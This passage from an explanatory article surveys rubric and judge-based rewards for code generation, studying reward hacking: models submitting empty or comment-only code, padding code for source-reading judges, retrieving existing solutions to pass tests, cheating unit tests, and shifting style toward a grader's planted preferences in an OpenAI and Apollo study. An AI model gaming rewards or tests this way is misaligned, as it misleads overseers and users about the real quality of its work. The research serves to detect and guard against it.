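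Best-of-n had a similar problem, solving fewer HumanEval+ tasks on both Gemma models as the number of samples grew. Its ranker favors programs with few warnings, and a larger pool is more likely to include such a program that passes the examples but fails the hidden tests.

The paper's only author, who works at the software company Cerby, chose the techniques, built the versions of them that were tested and rated a sample of the outputs. The other human raters were his colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies, extracted their data, judged the code and was one of the models under test. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly agreed on which techniques did better, which makes the comparison between the loop and best-of-four more credible. Another team still needs to reproduce the exact figures.

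### Rewards for quality

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Over thousands of repetitions, the model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward that its designers never noticed, which researchers call reward hacking. Scale AI hasn't reported using its rubrics as rewards in training. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work and list reward hacking among the difficulties they expect.

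*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) gives the clearest example with code. Early experiments rewarded the model only for programs in which a detector found no security or maintainability problems, and the model learned to submit empty code or only comments, which have no such problems. The team then added a reward for working code. Kadam points out that the paper measures its gains with the same detectors that supplied the reward, so the gains may partly come from the model learning to satisfy those detectors.

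LLM judges can be exploited in subtler ways. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training on web-page tasks with rubrics for function, visual quality, layout and ease of use. When judges only read the source code, a model could raise its score by writing more code. The team then used a judge that opens the page in a browser and clicks through it. This judge gives no credit for extra code that does nothing on the page, but it can't see in the browser whether the underlying code is well organised.

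A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which isn't about code, trained a model on rubric scores and had strong judges compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded answers for covering many points and did little to penalise wordiness, irrelevance or factual errors. A code rubric that has criteria for documentation and input checks but none for needless code has the same gap.

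Some reported gains are real but smaller than they sound. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a 17.5% improvement on SWE-bench from a reward based on an LLM's rubric grading. The improvement is in completed patches, which are non-empty and don't cause an execution error but may not fix the bug. Few models in the study produced correct patches often enough to compare.

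What a reward measures also seems to matter more than whether it involves running code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared several kinds of reward on four models. Rewards based on static checks, which don't run the code, beat rewards based on running tests on three of them. Rewards for surface format or for similarity to a reference solution often improved one benchmark and hurt another. With one narrow reward that was easy to satisfy, a model called DiffuCoder fell from 0.652 to 0.494 on HumanEval.

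Training on quality can work when the reward also requires passing tests. One technique in Kadam's experiment rewarded the two Gemma models only for programs that passed their tests and triggered no warnings. With best-of-four sampling, the trained models had 12.9 and 14.0 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, compared with 19.2 and 20.7 for the untrained ones. Most of the benefit was in the measure the training optimised, as the judge's scores rose by only 0.03 and 0.17 points and results on the new contests didn't change measurably.

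Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric more cautiously. Their agent, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, worked through bug fixes one step at a time. At intervals it proposed several ways to continue, and a second model picked one using four equally weighted criteria:

- whether the agent follows a set workflow, such as reproducing the bug first
- how much useful information the step yields
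- whether it draws on what the agent has already learned
- whether it avoids careless errors and loops

One team kept a finished run as training data only if the patch passed its tests and the run also passed a rubric. The team reports that a model trained on 500 such runs solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than one trained on runs filtered by tests alone. The rubric graded how the agent worked, not the code it wrote. The trained model was never trained against the rubric in a loop, so it had little opportunity to learn the rubric's weaknesses. The model used for the rubric also saw the developers' fix, which wouldn't be available for new work.

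### What a model believes the grader wants

A model can also adjust its code to suit a grader that doesn't exist. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They had an LLM write thousands of fake style guides, news articles and memos to plant beliefs in a model. The documents describe an OpenAI grader that favours certain coding habits, including defensive code, which catches errors and returns a fallback value. The documents are invented, so they are not evidence of what real graders reward.

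The method gives two copies of one model opposite beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. The first copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers defensive code and users prefer code that stops with an error. The second trains on documents that swap the two preferences. In an invented example, the first copy then writes defensive code in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, so the model has followed the grader by 50 percentage points. The team did the same for quotation marks and for two ways of building a list, and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

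It applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the preferences that the documents attributed to the grader more than earlier versions did. Their tendency to follow preferences attributed to anyone else increased little. The increase for the grader's preferences was clear on short Python tasks and mixed on more realistic agentic tasks.

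The team also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on unit tests. On the choice between ways of building a list, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the cheating one.

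These results come mostly from short tasks and, for o3, from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also caution that the fake documents may change a model in unintended ways. The study didn't use rubrics or measure code quality, but it is relevant to rubrics because some models write differently depending on what they think the grader likes. If a model knows that a rubric rewards defensive code, its score on that rubric is weaker evidence of how it will write for a user who wants something else.

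### Tests as a gate

A common remedy is to give no reward unless the code passes its tests, and to use the quality score only to rank the code that does. The tests then act like a blocker in a rubric, and an empty file earns nothing. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this approach for rewards based on preferences, which include most judgments of quality.

A gate is safer than a weighted sum, because in a sum a high enough score for tidiness can make up for a fault elsewhere, as with the two patches for the SymPy crash. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026), for example, adds up four components, one of them a style checker's score, with weights the user can adjust.

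But models can game the tests too. In one set of training runs by the Qwen team, 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the reward favoured looking up the answer. The team began filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring how the agent reached its patch. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to everything that passed, the pass rate fell from about 69% to 61% even though the model solved many more tasks honestly.

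A gate also means the rubric only compares pieces of code that both work, which is the comparison it has been worst at. Its mistakes there do less harm, since the worst outcome is messier code rather than broken code. But training can still push the model steadily towards whatever the rubric wrongly rewards, such as long comments.

### Measures kept out of training

Anyone who trains a model on a score also needs at least one measure of the same quality that wasn't used in training. If the trained score rises and the other measure doesn't, the model has probably learned to satisfy the scorer. Kadam found this pattern when he compared 66 published techniques on one model. Of the 29 meant to improve security, 23 got fewer warnings than best-of-n from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs than best-of-n that were both secure and working.

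The second measure needs to work differently from the first. Two analysers with similar rules will reward the same tricks, and a second LLM judge may share the first one's bias toward long code. Running the program, attacking it or having maintainers review a sample gives a more independent check. This check also becomes less reliable if developers consult it too often, because choosing the training run that does best on it is another form of selection.

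Other remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out some criteria at random at each training step so that the list keeps changing. Dropout makes it harder for the model to exploit one badly worded criterion, but it doesn't help when the rubric is missing a criterion.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their graders. In its experiments, several rewards failed and then worked again after repairs. This fits the conclusion but doesn't prove it for every reward. Rebuilding graders is sensible anyway, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder for judges to spot.

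### Comparison at equal compute

Making several attempts at a task improves results even if the technique adds nothing, so the fair comparison is with best-of-n at a similar number of calls. Of the 66 techniques Kadam compared, 51 beat a single attempt on every measure of their target. Only one beat best-of-n on its main measure by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse.

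A rubric used for selection is usually one part of a best-of-n procedure, so a company that reports a gain from "rubric-guided" generation should also report the result when tests or an analyser pick the winner from the same number of attempts. The Scale AI experiment did something close to this by giving every method the same 16 patches, so the leading method's advantage can't come from extra attempts.

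Equal compute is hard to define exactly, though. Kadam counted calls to the model, not the amount of text it produced, and a short critique takes less compute than a full program. The count also leaves out the hours spent training some of the models, so those models used more compute than the comparison shows.
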